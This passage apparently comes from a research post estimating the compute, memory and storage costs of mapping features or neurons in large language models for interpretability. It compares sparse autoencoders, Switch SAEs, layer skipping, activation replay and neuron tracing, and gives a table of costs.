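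Shone and Dunlap looked at what neurons add to the model's output as well as what activates them. On Llama 3.1 8B, one neuron adds the name "John" both in a prompt about a password cracker called John the Ripper and in one about who wrote the last of the four Gospels. An automated description of what activates the neuron doesn't mention "John". They also found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, but that most of those neurons represent related concepts, so a fact can be readable even though no single neuron contains it.

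*LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) questions how far these results extend. It applies the same limit, a 2.9% rise in loss, to 23 open models and finds that larger models need a smaller share of their neurons but a larger number of them. From the smallest to the largest Gemma 3 model, the share fell from 38% to 22%, while the number needed per token rose from about 14,000 to 286,000. For the largest model, a 50-token prompt would involve about 14 million active neurons, roughly 1,400 times as many as the features in a CLT graph with 200 active per token. This comparison favors the CLT, because replacing a model's MLPs with one raises loss by more than 2.9%. Still, nobody could trace or read that many neurons, so a graph has to leave out nearly all of them.

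inneratom-ai also found that the expert neurons in two mixture-of-experts models look selective largely because each expert receives only certain tokens. Whether this is true of the model that Tigges and colleagues studied is unknown. testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, praises the neuron research but notes that outsiders can't tell whether it applies to laboratories' unpublished architectures.

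According to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises coverage by MIT Technology Review, Chris Potts of Stanford University called Cammarata's essay little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of how a leading model works.

The evidence is strong enough that researchers should try neurons before training transcoders on a new model, especially for later layers. But it doesn't show that neurons can replace dictionaries for rare or very specific concepts, and tests of complete circuits have mostly used short, simple prompts.

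### What neurons still cost

Neurons need labels, just as features do. The example frontier model has 100 layers and vectors of 10,000 numbers. In the standard transformer design, each of its MLPs has four times as many neurons as the vector has numbers, so the model has 4 million neurons, or 8 million labels if each sign gets its own. Two calculations give the up-front cost:

- Labels, at 7 × 10¹⁴ FLOP each: 5.6 × 10²¹ FLOP
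- Running the model over 10 billion tokens to find example passages: 2 × 1.2 × 10¹¹ × 10¹⁰ = 2.4 × 10²¹ FLOP

The total is 8 × 10²¹ FLOP, or about 4,400 H100-hours. Testing each label thoroughly would take more compute, as would describing what each neuron outputs as well as what activates it.

Mixture-of-experts models have more neurons than dense models trained with the same compute. A trillion-parameter model with vectors of 7,168 numbers, like Kimi K2, has roughly 46 million neurons if each neuron uses three parameter vectors of that length. Labelling both the positive and negative activations of every neuron would take about 6.5 × 10²² FLOP.

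Labs would still have to compute and read a graph for every prompt. RelP also freezes the attention patterns, so neuron graphs, like transcoder graphs, leave attention unexplained.

### Which savings multiply?

Savings from different methods multiply when the methods reduce different parts of the arithmetic. Sparse kernels cut five of the six matrix products and Switch SAEs shrink the sixth, so together they could reduce training compute by a factor of up to 60. Mapping fewer layers multiplies that saving because it requires fewer dictionaries.

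Other savings overlap. Sharing one dictionary among ten layers removes the same nine dictionaries as training one only at every tenth layer. Replay saves less compute if a laboratory has already shortened training, as the near-complete map shows. Neuron tracing replaces the dictionaries, so a laboratory that relies on it gains nothing from reducing the compute used to train dictionaries.

The table applies the savings to the middle case, a model that took 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train and has a billion features per layer. Each of the first four rows includes the savings in the rows above it.

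| Method | FLOP | Share of training compute |
|---|---|---|
| One ordinary SAE per layer | 3 × 10²⁸ | 100 times |
| With ideal sparse kernels (6 times less) | 5 × 10²⁷ | 17 times |
| With Switch SAEs (10 times less) | 5 × 10²⁶ | 1.7 times |
| At every tenth layer only (10 times less) | 5 × 10²⁵ | 17% |
| Neurons instead of dictionaries, all layers | 8 × 10²¹ | 0.003% |

Labelling the 10 billion features that remain when only every tenth layer is kept would add about 2% of the model's training compute. The factor of 10 for Switch SAEs is the least certain number in the table, because it comes from work on GPT-2 small with far narrower dictionaries. If the real factor were 3, the map would take 56% of training compute instead of 17%. Running time would fall less than the FLOP count would.

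The map in the neuron row labels 8 million neurons instead of 10 billion features. It is near-complete only if combinations of neurons can account for the rare concepts that the extra features would have represented.

Memory and storage would remain difficult even for the reduced dictionary map. Lower precision would cut the memory needed for each dictionary from the capacity of 2,500 H100s to that of 1,000, and Switch SAEs wouldn't reduce it further. Mapping every tenth layer and replaying activations would together cut storage from 5 exabytes to about 240 petabytes, still more than twice what Gemma Scope 2 used.

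For a survey map, which already takes only 0.2% of training compute in the middle case, the same methods make dictionary training cheaper than running the subject model. With residual-stream dictionaries at every tenth layer, and five sparsity levels as before, the costs are:

- Training the dictionaries: 5.3 × 10²³ ÷ 30 ÷ 60 = 2.9 × 10²⁰ FLOP
- Collecting 8 billion tokens of activations: 1.9 × 10²¹ FLOP
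- Collecting an eighteenth as many and replaying them: 1.1 × 10²⁰ FLOP

Replay now cuts the total from 2.2 × 10²¹ to 4.0 × 10²⁰ FLOP, although it would have saved almost no compute in the original survey. The reduced total is about 220 H100-hours, or roughly a millionth of the compute used to train the model.
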